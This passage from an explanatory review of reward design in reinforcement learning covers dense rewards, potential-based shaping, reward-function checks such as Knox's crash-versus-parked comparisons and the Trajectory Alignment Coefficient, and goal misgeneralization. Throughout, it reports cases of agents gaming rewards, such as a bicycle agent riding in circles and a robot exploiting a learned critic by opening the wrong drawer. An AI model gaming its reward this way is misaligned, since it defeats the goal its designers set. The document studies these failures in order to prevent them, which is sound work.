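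It also matters whether the reward is for something the agent needs to learn. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember where the path goes. The table shows how often agents with five types of memory succeeded under different rewards.

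| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 for success only | 14–20% |
| Also 0.1 for progress along the path | 26–75% |
| Also a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 2–7% |
| Also −1/128 for each step off the path | 0% |

The second and third rewards are equally dense, but one improved the agents, while the other, given for re-entering squares, made them much worse. Collecting the re-entry reward forever would be worth only about 0.16, compared with 1 for success, so it didn't change the best policy. But agents could find it much more easily than they could find the end of the path.

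The penalty in the last row didn't change the best policy either, because a perfect run never leaves the path. But the agents learned only to avoid the penalty by moving around on squares they had already found to be safe. A reward of −1 per step can't be avoided this way, because it applies equally on every square. On another task, where the agents had nowhere to stay without being penalized, a similar penalty did little harm.

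Distance to the goal is a popular dense reward, but it can leave an agent stuck at a wall, as in the earlier example with tiers. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, corrects for this by also rewarding closeness to the goal in a graph of the states the agent has moved between. This made existing methods more successful in simulated mazes but roughly doubled the training time.

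### Faster training with the same final result

A good dense reward can speed up training without making the final policy worse. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to align crystals for materials science experiments. The agent sees the crystal's X-ray scattering pattern and chooses two angles by which a robot arm rotates the crystal. A run succeeds when the crystal is within five degrees of a suitable orientation.

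Their dense reward for step *t* is

$$R_t = \frac{100\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)}{d_0 \sqrt{t}}$$

where *d* is the angular distance to the nearest suitable orientation and *d*₀ is its value at the start. The agent gets another 100 for reaching the target within 50 steps. Dividing by √*t* makes early progress worth more. It also prevents the agent from profiting by going back and forth, because moving away costs more than moving the same distance back earns one step later.

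The researchers compared this with a sparse reward of −1 per step and 100 at the target. The agent trained more slowly with the sparse reward but performed equally well by the end. The researchers ran the comparison only in simulation, on one type of crystal, with five training runs.

For this team, the dense reward mainly saved computing time, but it would matter much more if they had to train on the real instrument. Each X-ray pattern takes at least a minute to record, so the 200,000 steps they used for this type of crystal would take about 139 days. A dense reward that halved the number of steps would save ten weeks.

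### Choosing between them

A sparse reward is a good choice if a program can detect when the goal is reached and the untrained agent sometimes reaches it. The designer then doesn't have to guess how the agent should get there, which may justify slower training.

If the agent almost never succeeds, the designer can try easier starting positions before changing the reward. Oppliger and colleagues did this for the less symmetrical crystals, even though their reward was already dense. Training began within 15 degrees of the target, and the range grew by 15 degrees each time the success rate passed 90%. A temporary bonus for seeing new things may also help. On the invisible path, such a bonus raised one agent's success rate from 16% to 56%, but another's only from 14% to 18%. Unlike easier starts, these bonuses can change which policy is best.

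A dense reward suits a goal that builds up over time, such as clean floors or a comfortable ride, because the task reward itself should vary from step to step. Using a dense reward to guide the agent towards a distant event is riskier. It should reward necessary progress soon after it happens, and the agent shouldn't be able to earn more by repeating or delaying that progress. Some forms of reward shaping are guaranteed not to change the best policy. The same questions apply to partial credit for language models, which often get a reward only after a complete response.

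The strongest case for dense rewards is that some tasks are impossible to learn without guidance. At one attempt per second, opening a 20-step lock by chance takes about 12 days on average, and a 30-step lock takes about 34 years. Until the lock first opens, an agent whose value estimates start at zero learns nothing from a sparse reward, even a correct one. Experiments that find sparse rewards as good as dense ones can't include such tasks, because the agents with sparse rewards would never begin to learn. Vasan and colleagues' robots reached their targets by chance every few minutes, so their results are little evidence about tasks where success by chance would take years.

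## Can guidance be added without changing the goal?

Rewards that guide an agent towards a distant goal add to what the agent maximises. If the agent can earn more from these rewards than from reaching the goal, it will learn to collect them instead.

### Rewards for going in circles

The robot in the first section that earned 1 for each move towards the goal could collect reward forever by stepping back and forth. A large reward for finishing doesn't fix this. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal from the last position earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Each round trip then earns 1, so without discounting, the bicycle always earns more by making another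 round trip before it finishes.

The example is based on a real case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say that they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Half of each circle brought it closer to the goal and earned reward, and the other half went unpunished.

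The obvious repair is to charge as much for moving away as the agent earns for moving closer.

### Rewarding a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method, *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the task reward plus a shaping reward:

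$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. The guidance then adds 1 for each step closer and subtracts 1 for each step away. The table shows three routes that start five steps from the goal, with a task reward of −1 per step.

| Route | Moves closer | Moves away | Shaping | Task return | Training return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
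| Direct | 5 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| One step back on the way | 6 | 1 | 5 | −7 | −2 |
| Ten round trips, then direct | 15 | 10 | 5 | −25 | −20 |

Shaping adds exactly 5 to every successful path and 0 to every loop. The training return is always 5 higher than the task return, so the ranking of routes and the gaps between their returns don't change. But the agent can now tell good moves from bad ones before it reaches the goal, because a good move gives −1 + 1 = 0 and a bad one gives −1 − 1 = −2.

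The method also works for subgoals. In Hungry Thirsty, the designer could set the potential to 5 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is. Drinking would add 5 to the reward, but becoming thirsty again would subtract 5, so the agent couldn't gain by staying at the water.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus the agent can collect only once can't build up through repetition, but can still change which runs score higher. For example, a robot that loses 1 point per step and gains 5 for visiting a landmark will make a four-step detour to visit it. If the 5 points came from a higher potential at the landmark, the robot would lose them again on leaving.

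### Why the ranking stays the same

Suppose a run passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels out in a *telescoping sum*. If terminal states have a potential of 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent can't choose where it starts, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks towards 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

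The cancellation happens within each run, regardless of what the agent knows. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out that the guarantee therefore also covers agents that see only part of the state.

The original proof works with single actions. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the highest expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*. It equals the expected reward plus the discounted best *Q* in the next state. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(*s*′) on the right, gives

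$$Q(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the same equation as before, with the training reward in place of the task reward and *Q* − Φ in place of *Q*. The best return under the training reward is therefore *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(*s*), so the best action does not change.

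The theorem assumes a finite number of states. Without discounting, it also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. This condition is strict, since a policy that keeps a robot bumping into a wall violates it. Muslimani and colleagues add that in tasks without a time limit, shaping preserves the whole ranking of distributions over runs only when those distributions share a starting distribution. In the example, shaping would add 2 to a run that starts two steps away and 5 to a run that starts five steps away, so it could change how the two runs compare.

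Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only general way to change rewards without changing the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Adding a constant *c* to every step's reward, as in the section on goal-irrelevant outcomes, is the same as giving every state a potential of *c*/(γ − 1), as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In a task with terminal states, the potential should drop to 0 at the end. A plain constant leaves out that correction, so it can make an agent prefer shorter or longer runs.

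### Endings, time limits and discount factors

Because terminal states have a potential of 0, shaping can give a larger immediate reward for failure than for progress. Suppose the robot is five steps from the goal and next to lava, which ends the run. Its potential is −5, so stepping into the lava immediately earns 0 − (−5) = 5, while a step towards the goal earns only 1. Over the whole run, shaping adds the same amount whether the robot dies or succeeds, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But an untrained agent hasn't yet learned what rewards follow each step, so it may initially favour the lava.

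The designer could add 10 to every non-terminal potential. The agent would then receive a shaping penalty of 5 for stepping into the lava, but its largest shaping penalty, 9, would come on the final step into the goal.

Shaping can also favor the wrong policy when runs stop after a fixed number of steps. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, nothing else counts, and every run starts five steps from the goal. The potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, and there is no discounting. Policy A always ends one step short of the goal, so it gains 4 from shaping. Policy B reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends where it started, so it averages 0.5 × (1 + 5) + 0.5 × 0 = 3. A gets the higher training reward even though it never succeeds. Setting the potential to 0 after the last step corrects the order, because A then gets 5 and B gets 5.5.

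Müller and Kudenko set the potential to 0 whenever a run stops, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep its usual value at the time limit. The potential should be 0 if the time limit is part of the task. It should keep its usual value if the program stops the run only to start another and the learning algorithm adds its estimate of the return still to come.

The γ in the shaping formula must also match the one in the return. For example, Khabibullaev and Dandekar use potentials that start at −1 and rise to 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still at the start earns −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 per step. Over their limit of 324 steps, this totals 3.24 without discounting, more than three times the largest possible task reward. With discounting, it totals about 0.96, slightly less than the 1 that shaping adds to a successful run. So a designer who uses different discount factors for training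 and evaluation should put the training one in the formula.

### A head start for the agent's estimates

Potential-based shaping is closely related to Sutton and Barto's advice, in the first section, to put knowledge about the route into the agent's initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards, while the other instead starts with estimates for each state that are higher by that state's potential. Given the same experiences, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts.

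For instance, suppose the first agent's estimates start at 0 and it moves from five steps away to four, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. Its target is −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, so its estimate doesn't change. The second agent starts with estimates of −5 and −4 for the two states. Its target is −1 − 4 = −5, so its estimate doesn't change either. If they step back instead, both have an error of −2 and lower their estimates in proportion to it.

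The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions only by the differences between estimates, as most agents do. An agent that keeps its estimates in a table therefore doesn't need shaping rewards. Starting values are hard to set in a neural network, so shaping is still useful there.

The equivalence also explains how shaping can slow an agent down. Wiewiora warns that a poor potential can slow the search for the goal as much as initial estimates that are too low.

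Müller and Kudenko show that even an ideal potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. In a 25-by-25 grid, they set each state's potential to the highest return available from it. An agent whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at −1 or 1 hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. With this potential, the best action has a training reward of 0 and every other action has less. If an agent's estimates start above 0, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. An agent that starts below 0 may settle for the first bad action it tries, because the reward can still be higher than its estimates for the other actions.

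In Q-learning's first update, a move looks better than expected only if its training reward is above (1 − γ)*Q*₀, where *Q*₀ is the initial estimate. Müller and Kudenko therefore shift all non-terminal potentials by a constant, which changes the reward for every ordinary step by

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_0 - r$$

where *r* is the usual task reward per step. After this shift, moves to more promising states tend to look better than expected and other moves tend to look worse.

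Three initial estimates were tested in a gridworld with a reward only at the goal. For each one, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. The shift was riskier when each step gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and estimates starting at 0, it lowers every potential by 20, so the agent earns an extra 20 when a run ends, even if the program cut the run off before the agent reached the goal. Some agents learned very quickly, while others kept returning to a square where an earlier run had been cut off.

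They also tested the shift with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the shift that cancelled the step penalty gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, shaping helped with shifts of zero or less, but positive shifts left performance close to zero.

A correctly applied shift, like the potential function as a whole, affects how the agent learns but not which policies are good, so it is effectively a hyperparameter. A designer can tune either one after writing the task reward without changing the goal, whereas tuning a plain bonus can change it.

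### Four kinds of guidance in the same maze

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared several kinds of guidance on two 9 × 9 grids. One has a wall and the other has a line of lava, each with a single opening. The agent is a neural network that sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area of the grid. The table shows the average success rate over training, with ten runs for each entry.

| Guidance | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
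|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Potential from shortest path | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Bonus for getting closer, no charge for moving away | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

None of the 20 agents with the plain bonus learned the task. Going back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and repeating this forever earns a discounted return of about 2, which is about as much as reaching the goal.

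The shortest-path potential helped on the lava grid because unguided agents mostly failed by not finding the opening. The straight-line potential, which could point agents at the lava, had no clear benefit. It also made agents end in lava more often early in training, as the rule for terminal states predicts. With the larger view, 53% of runs in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without guidance.

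On the wall grid, unguided agents already did well. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed agents down, and three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward for standing still far from the goal, and tried a shift that turned this reward into a penalty. Two of ten agents still failed, so the cause is unknown.

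The experiment used one algorithm on two small grids and didn't retune the hyperparameters for each kind of guidance, so some of the failures might be avoidable. The only potential that helped required the designer to know the exact shortest path on a complete map, which is easy to get in a simulator but often unavailable elsewhere.

### Fading the guidance out

A designer can also phase guidance out during training. The training reward is *r* + *wF*, where *r* is the task reward, *F* is any kind of guidance, and the weight *w* falls from 1 to 0. Knox lists this among the methods that can leave the best policy unchanged, since by the end the agent is maximising only the task reward.

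That doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the best policy. If an agent riding a bicycle has learned to go in circles by the time *w* reaches 0, it then has only a sparse reward to learn from, and it may be less likely to reach the goal by chance than an untrained agent. It seems safer to start fading the guidance only once the agent is succeeding at the task itself. The schedule also has to be tuned, and some researchers search for shaping weights and hyperparameters together.

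Another option on Knox's list is to use the shaped reward only within a larger search that selects candidates by task reward. For example, the designer could train ten agents with different guidance and keep the one with the highest task return. The designer would then reject circling agents even if they had earned a high shaped reward.

The potential can also change during training. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee still holds, so its method keeps improving the potential as the agent learns. However, Müller and Kudenko point out that shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to choosing the agent's initial value estimates, and that estimates learned under an old potential may fit the new one badly.

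### Plotting both returns

Whichever kind of guidance the designer chooses, Knox recommends first writing a reward function without shaping and then, if necessary, adding the shaping as a separate function. A reader can then see which numbers express the goal, which was impossible with the four numbers that worked best in Hungry Thirsty. Knox examined eight driving papers with shaping in detail, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the rest of the reward function.

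Keeping the task reward separate from the guidance also lets the designer plot the task return and the training return on the same graph during training. If both rise, the guidance is probably helping. If the training return rises while the task return stays flat or falls, the agent is probably collecting guidance rewards instead of pursuing the goal. If neither rises, the agent hasn't learned to collect even the guidance rewards, and the problem is more likely to be in the learning algorithm.

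With a sparse task reward, the task return can also stay at zero for a long time even when training is going well, so it helps to know how much a successful run would earn. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, going straight to the goal earns about 2 in total with the plain bonus. Their failed agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 from the bonus alone in each run that timed out. A designer who saw only the training return might have mistaken this for excellent progress, even though the task return would have been 0.

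Potential-based shaping allows a stricter test because the gap between the two returns is known in advance. In the example with five steps to the goal, the gap should be exactly 5 in every completed run. Any other value means there is a bug, such as a terminal state with a non-zero potential.

This test requires discounting both returns with the γ from the shaping formula. Many training logs add up the rewards without discounting them, which can be misleading. In the three runs with the shortest-path potential that never learned, timing out earned an undiscounted total of 2.51 to 2.77, while reaching the goal earned 2.11 to 2.14. A designer who chose the agent with the highest logged return could have picked one that never reached the goal.

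The graph can't reveal a mistake in the task reward itself. If the task reward ranks a reckless drive above a parked car, both curves can rise while the driving gets worse.

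## How can a reward function be checked before training?

Adding up the rewards for different outcomes before training can reveal that a reward function ranks them in the wrong order. Suppose a car gets 1 for each block it drives and −1 for a crash. If it drives four blocks and crashes on the fifth, its return is 4 − 1 = 3. If it stays parked, its return is 0. The reward function ranks the crash above staying parked, even though it rewards progress and penalizes crashing.

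### A crash halfway against a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues made this comparison for published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and characterised the reward functions of 10 in full, mostly by writing to the authors. For the nine in which the car could crash, they estimated the undiscounted return of a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and of a car that never moves. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed a higher return.

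The table shows the returns for five of them. The first three fail the test and the last two pass.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

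In the CARLA reward function, the car gains 1 for each metre of progress and loses 2 for leaving its lane. As Knox and colleagues interpret it, a collision with the maximum damage subtracts only 0.00002. Any crash more than two metres down the road therefore scores higher than staying parked, so this ranking hardly depends on their assumption that the car crashes halfway.

The reward function with the motion planner penalises a crash by 50 points, but a motionless car loses about 17 points per second for being below its desired speed, or about 6,000 by the time limit. The robot that fell into a hole to avoid further step penalties had the same incentive to end the episode early.

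One of the seven failures came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The other six were for ordinary driving.

Comparing runs can also reveal a badly chosen outcome variable. If progress is measured by the fraction of the route completed, a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway has the same average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues prefer the second service, and most commuters probably would too.

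### How much crash risk does the reward accept?

The two reward functions that passed can still misrank gambles. An indifference point, which can help set a crash penalty, can also test one that somebody else has written. For the intersection, the crash probability *p* at which driving and waiting are equally good satisfies

$$(1-p)\times 0.8 + p\times(-10.1) = -1$$

This gives *p* = 0.165, so the reward function ranks driving above waiting even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing is 20 metres long. At the indifference point, the car completes about five crossings for each one that ends in a crash halfway, or 0.11 kilometres per collision.

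The reward function for driving through a crowd allows a collision every 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints its crash return as −515.71, but the reward function as described gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to 1.02.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers travel between collisions. Even under the stricter of the two reward functions, a crash rate 2,000 times as high as theirs would be acceptable, which implies that the drunk teenagers travel about 2,000 kilometres per collision. The estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies their risk by 37, so sober drivers of the same age would travel about 75,000 kilometres.

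These comparisons are rough because twenty metres at an intersection are more dangerous than twenty metres of average road, and the human figures count only collisions reported to the police. But nobody would accept a crash on one crossing in six, however crossings are converted to kilometres.

Designers may have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. If the penalty is very high, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it gets more reward by staying parked, and then it never practices driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Both options require the designer to decide on the true value first.

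### What a reader needs to run the test

To calculate a return, a reader needs the reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run. For example, a reward of 1 per step adds up to 1,200 over a two-minute drive with ten steps per second, but only 120 with one step per second, while the penalty for a crash stays the same. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed fully described all four, so they had to ask the other nine research teams for the missing details.

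Shaping makes published results even harder to interpret. Thirteen papers clearly used it, two more arguably did, and only four clearly did not. One of the shaped reward functions penalizes lane changes, which discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight shaped reward functions in detail, and only three came from papers that reported the agents' returns. For the other five, a reader can't easily tell whether a car crashed because the algorithm learned badly or because it successfully optimized a bad reward.

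In a small environment, a computer can check a reward function by calculating the best policy directly. One method, *value iteration*, starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. When the values stop changing, the best action in each state is the one with the highest expected return.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) uses this method to teach students to diagnose problems in a gridworld with pits. If falling into a pit earns 20, the best policy is to head for the nearest pit, and Q-learning found this policy in all ten training runs. In another example, the agent's behaviour looked the same, but value iteration showed that it wasn't optimal under the reward. The tool's creators had initially blamed the reward in this case too.

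Value iteration covers every policy, including ones the designer would never think to compare. But it requires the exact probability of each outcome and a manageable number of states, so designers can't use it to check a reward function for a car on real roads.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

For larger problems, a designer can compare a sample of runs and summarise the results in a single score. Muslimani and colleagues propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking matches a person's. The person says which run in each pair is better, or that they are equally good. The reward function ranks the same pairs by return. The coefficient is

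$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where *P* is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X*₀ counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward function, and *Y*₀ counts those that are tied only in the person's ranking. The score ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

With four agreements, one disagreement and no ties, the score is (4 − 1)/√(5 × 5) = 0.6. Adding a sixth pair that the person ranks but the reward function ties lowers the score to 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

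The calculation requires varied runs, but not a trained agent or a known correct reward function. If the runs are all similar, they can't reveal mistakes in how the reward function scores other behavior. Muslimani and colleagues collected their runs from agents partially trained with different reward functions, but human demonstrations would also work. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 runs correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200, so a person may not have to rank many.

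The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, however serious the mistake. In the earlier example with a safe drive, a parked car, a crash and a one-in-ten chance of a crash, the reward function gets five of the six pairs right and scores 0.67. Its one mistake is to rank the risky drive above the parked car. A reward function that got that pair right but ranked the parked car above the safe drive would also score 0.67, although the first would lead to reckless driving and the second would keep the car parked. The designer should therefore check which pairs the reward function ranks wrongly, as well as the score.

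### Does the score help practitioners?

Muslimani and colleagues first tested the score with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The participants saw 12 ranked runs of Hungry Thirsty and, over several rounds, chose the better of two reward functions. The researchers determined which function was better by training agents with three algorithms and a range of hyperparameters and measuring how long the agents avoided hunger.

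Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they had only the reward functions and the ranked runs. This rose to 93% with the score and to 95% with both the score and a chart of the two rankings. They also reported a lower mental workload.

However, the test favoured the score because the researchers generated the ranking from the task metric, which they also used to judge the trained agents. They told participants that the ranking came from an expert, but a real expert might rank some runs inconsistently or forget something that matters. The study also didn't count the time needed to produce a ranking.

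Muslimani, Du and colleagues ran a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each pair, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time participants changed the weights, they saw the new returns for both runs in each pair. Six of them also saw the score.

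The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final reward function. On average, the agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs if the participant had seen the score and 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and the results varied widely. The standard error in the group without the score was also 20 percentage points, which is possible with five participants only if one person's reward function led to a landing almost every time and the other four almost never did. If a second person's reward function in that group had worked as well, the difference would have roughly halved.

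The score also saved participants little work. They adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, although those who had it found the task less demanding.

A designer who changes the weights until the score is high is fitting the reward function to one set of comparisons, so the score may overstate how well the function ranks other runs. It would be better to reserve some comparisons for the final check. The same applies to methods that learn the weights automatically, such as the one Muslimani and colleagues developed after their Lunar Lander study, which trains a reward function to maximise a smoothed version of the score.

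### Writing tests instead of weights

Programmers often write tests before the code that has to pass them. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) applies this idea to specifying goals. A *pass-fail test* checks whether a whole run meets a requirement, and an *indicative test* measures how well the run did. For a simulated two-legged robot that should run, the requirements are an upright torso, a torso height above 1.2 and a speed of 8.

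The designer doesn't need to choose weights for these requirements. To decide which of two runs is better, the method follows these steps:

1. If both runs pass every pass-fail test, it treats them as equal.
2. Otherwise, it prefers the run that passes more tests.
3. If they pass the same number, it compares them on the test that earlier runs failed most often, and then on easier ones.
4. If they are still tied, it compares their indicative measurements.

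A neural network learns a return function from these comparisons, and a second network learns per-step rewards that add up to the return. Both keep changing while the agent trains. The designer can therefore check the tests before training by applying them to invented runs, but can't check the final reward function because it doesn't exist yet.

In the running task, the benchmark's reward function gives height three times as much weight as uprightness. An agent trained with it ran upright but still too low. The agent trained with tests met both requirements and ran equally fast, though it was less steady. Across several simulated robots, the method matched or beat the benchmark's rewards with one learning algorithm but did much worse on some tasks with another.

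Yu and colleagues built their tests from the measurements used in the benchmark's rewards. Their results suggest that tests can replace weights when the measurements are good, but don't show whether designers would choose good measurements themselves.

Counting the tests a run passes can also be a poor substitute for weights. Suppose a car's tests are no collision, arrival on time and a smooth ride. A run that is smooth and on time but ends in a collision at the destination passes two tests. A safe run that is late and jerky passes only one, so the method ranks the run with the collision higher. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the collision test priority over the others.

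### Distance from a correct reward

A *reward distance* measures how much two reward functions differ. Some versions ignore differences that don't affect the goal, such as those introduced by potential-based shaping. Muslimani and colleagues point out that these measures need a correct reward function for comparison, which a designer starting from a goal in words doesn't have. They are more useful for checking whether a training reward has moved away from an existing task reward. Researchers can also use them to test reward-design methods on problems with a known answer, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient instead.

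Even a small average error can be dangerous. Suppose a reward function scores 999 of 1,000 runs correctly but gives the remaining run a reward of 100 instead of 0, while a success is worth 10. Its average error is only 0.1, but an agent that can reliably repeat the misjudged run can get ten times as much reward per run as it would by succeeding.

### Predicting what training will amplify

A similar problem can arise when a neural network scores a robot's behaviour from camera images. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that had to open the middle drawer. Their reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates success from video frames and a written instruction. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54% when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

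Training with this reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training with a reward for completing the task raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6. A designer who watched only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings under the first reward.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training that penalises large departures from the initial policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the initial probability of each run by exp(reward / constant). An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the runs it can replace, even if success scores higher still.

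The initial rates in the table below are from the experiment. The scores are invented, and the constant is 0.5.

| Outcome | Initial rate | Score | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 17% | 0.60 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.55 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.10 | 46% |

Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common because it mostly replaces failures that score much lower. A designer can estimate this effect before training by running the initial policy, grouping its runs by outcome and comparing the groups' average scores.

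On a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube next to a decoy. Luo and colleagues used this check to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted, and didn't raise it in the other two. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies.

To fix this, they rendered each run again with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. With scores based on these images, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

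The check requires someone to recognise the wrong drawer as a separate outcome. It also can't give an average score to an outcome that the initial policy never produces, even though that outcome may appear later in training.

### When the reward is right but the learned goal is wrong

Unless the environment is small enough for an exact calculation, these checks cover only the comparisons that someone thought to make. A reward function for driving can rank crashes correctly and still give full reward to a car that blocks an ambulance. A coefficient of 1 means that the reward function ranked every pair in the sample correctly, but a learning algorithm may try millions of runs that weren't in the sample.

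Even if a reward function ranks every possible run correctly, the agent may learn a different goal. Suppose a robot trains on grids in which the goal square is always in the top right corner. Going to the goal and going to the top right corner earn the same return in every training run, so the robot could learn either. If someone moves the goal after training, the robot may still go to the corner. The reward function correctly gives it nothing there, but that won't change the robot's behavior if it has stopped learning.

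Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. Continued learning may correct it, but only after the agent has acted. An agent that plans ahead often chooses between plans using its learned estimates of their returns, and it receives the actual reward only after carrying out a plan. If the estimates are wrong about an unfamiliar plan that does permanent damage, the agent can correct them only after the damage is done.

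The designer cannot find this problem in advance by adding up returns, because the returns are correct. The designer can make it less likely by varying the training environments, for instance by moving the goal square, so that pursuing the intended goal earns a different return from pursuing a likely substitute. Finding out which goal the agent has learned still requires testing the trained policy in situations where those goals call for different actions.

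## What happens when the reward is adjusted by trial and error?

Most designers check a reward function by training an agent with it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them had refined it by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found the same practice throughout the driving papers they reviewed. Eighteen of the surveyed practitioners judged the reward by watching the trained agent, and only two scored example runs.

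Practitioners often changed the reward because learning had stalled, although an agent can stop improving even when its reward function is sound. When an agent stopped improving too early, 13 practitioners changed the reward function to help it learn, and 11 changed the algorithm or a hyperparameter. At least four did both. Only seven had changed the reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole.

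Fifteen of the 24 had started from a reward function someone else had written. A function that its first designer adjusted to suit one algorithm may then be used with a different one.

### What it means to overfit a reward function

In most of machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones. Booth and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards. They call the combination of algorithm, hyperparameters and environment a *learning context*. A reward function *r*₁ is *overfit* to a context *D*₁ if there is an alternative *r*₂ for which both of these hold:

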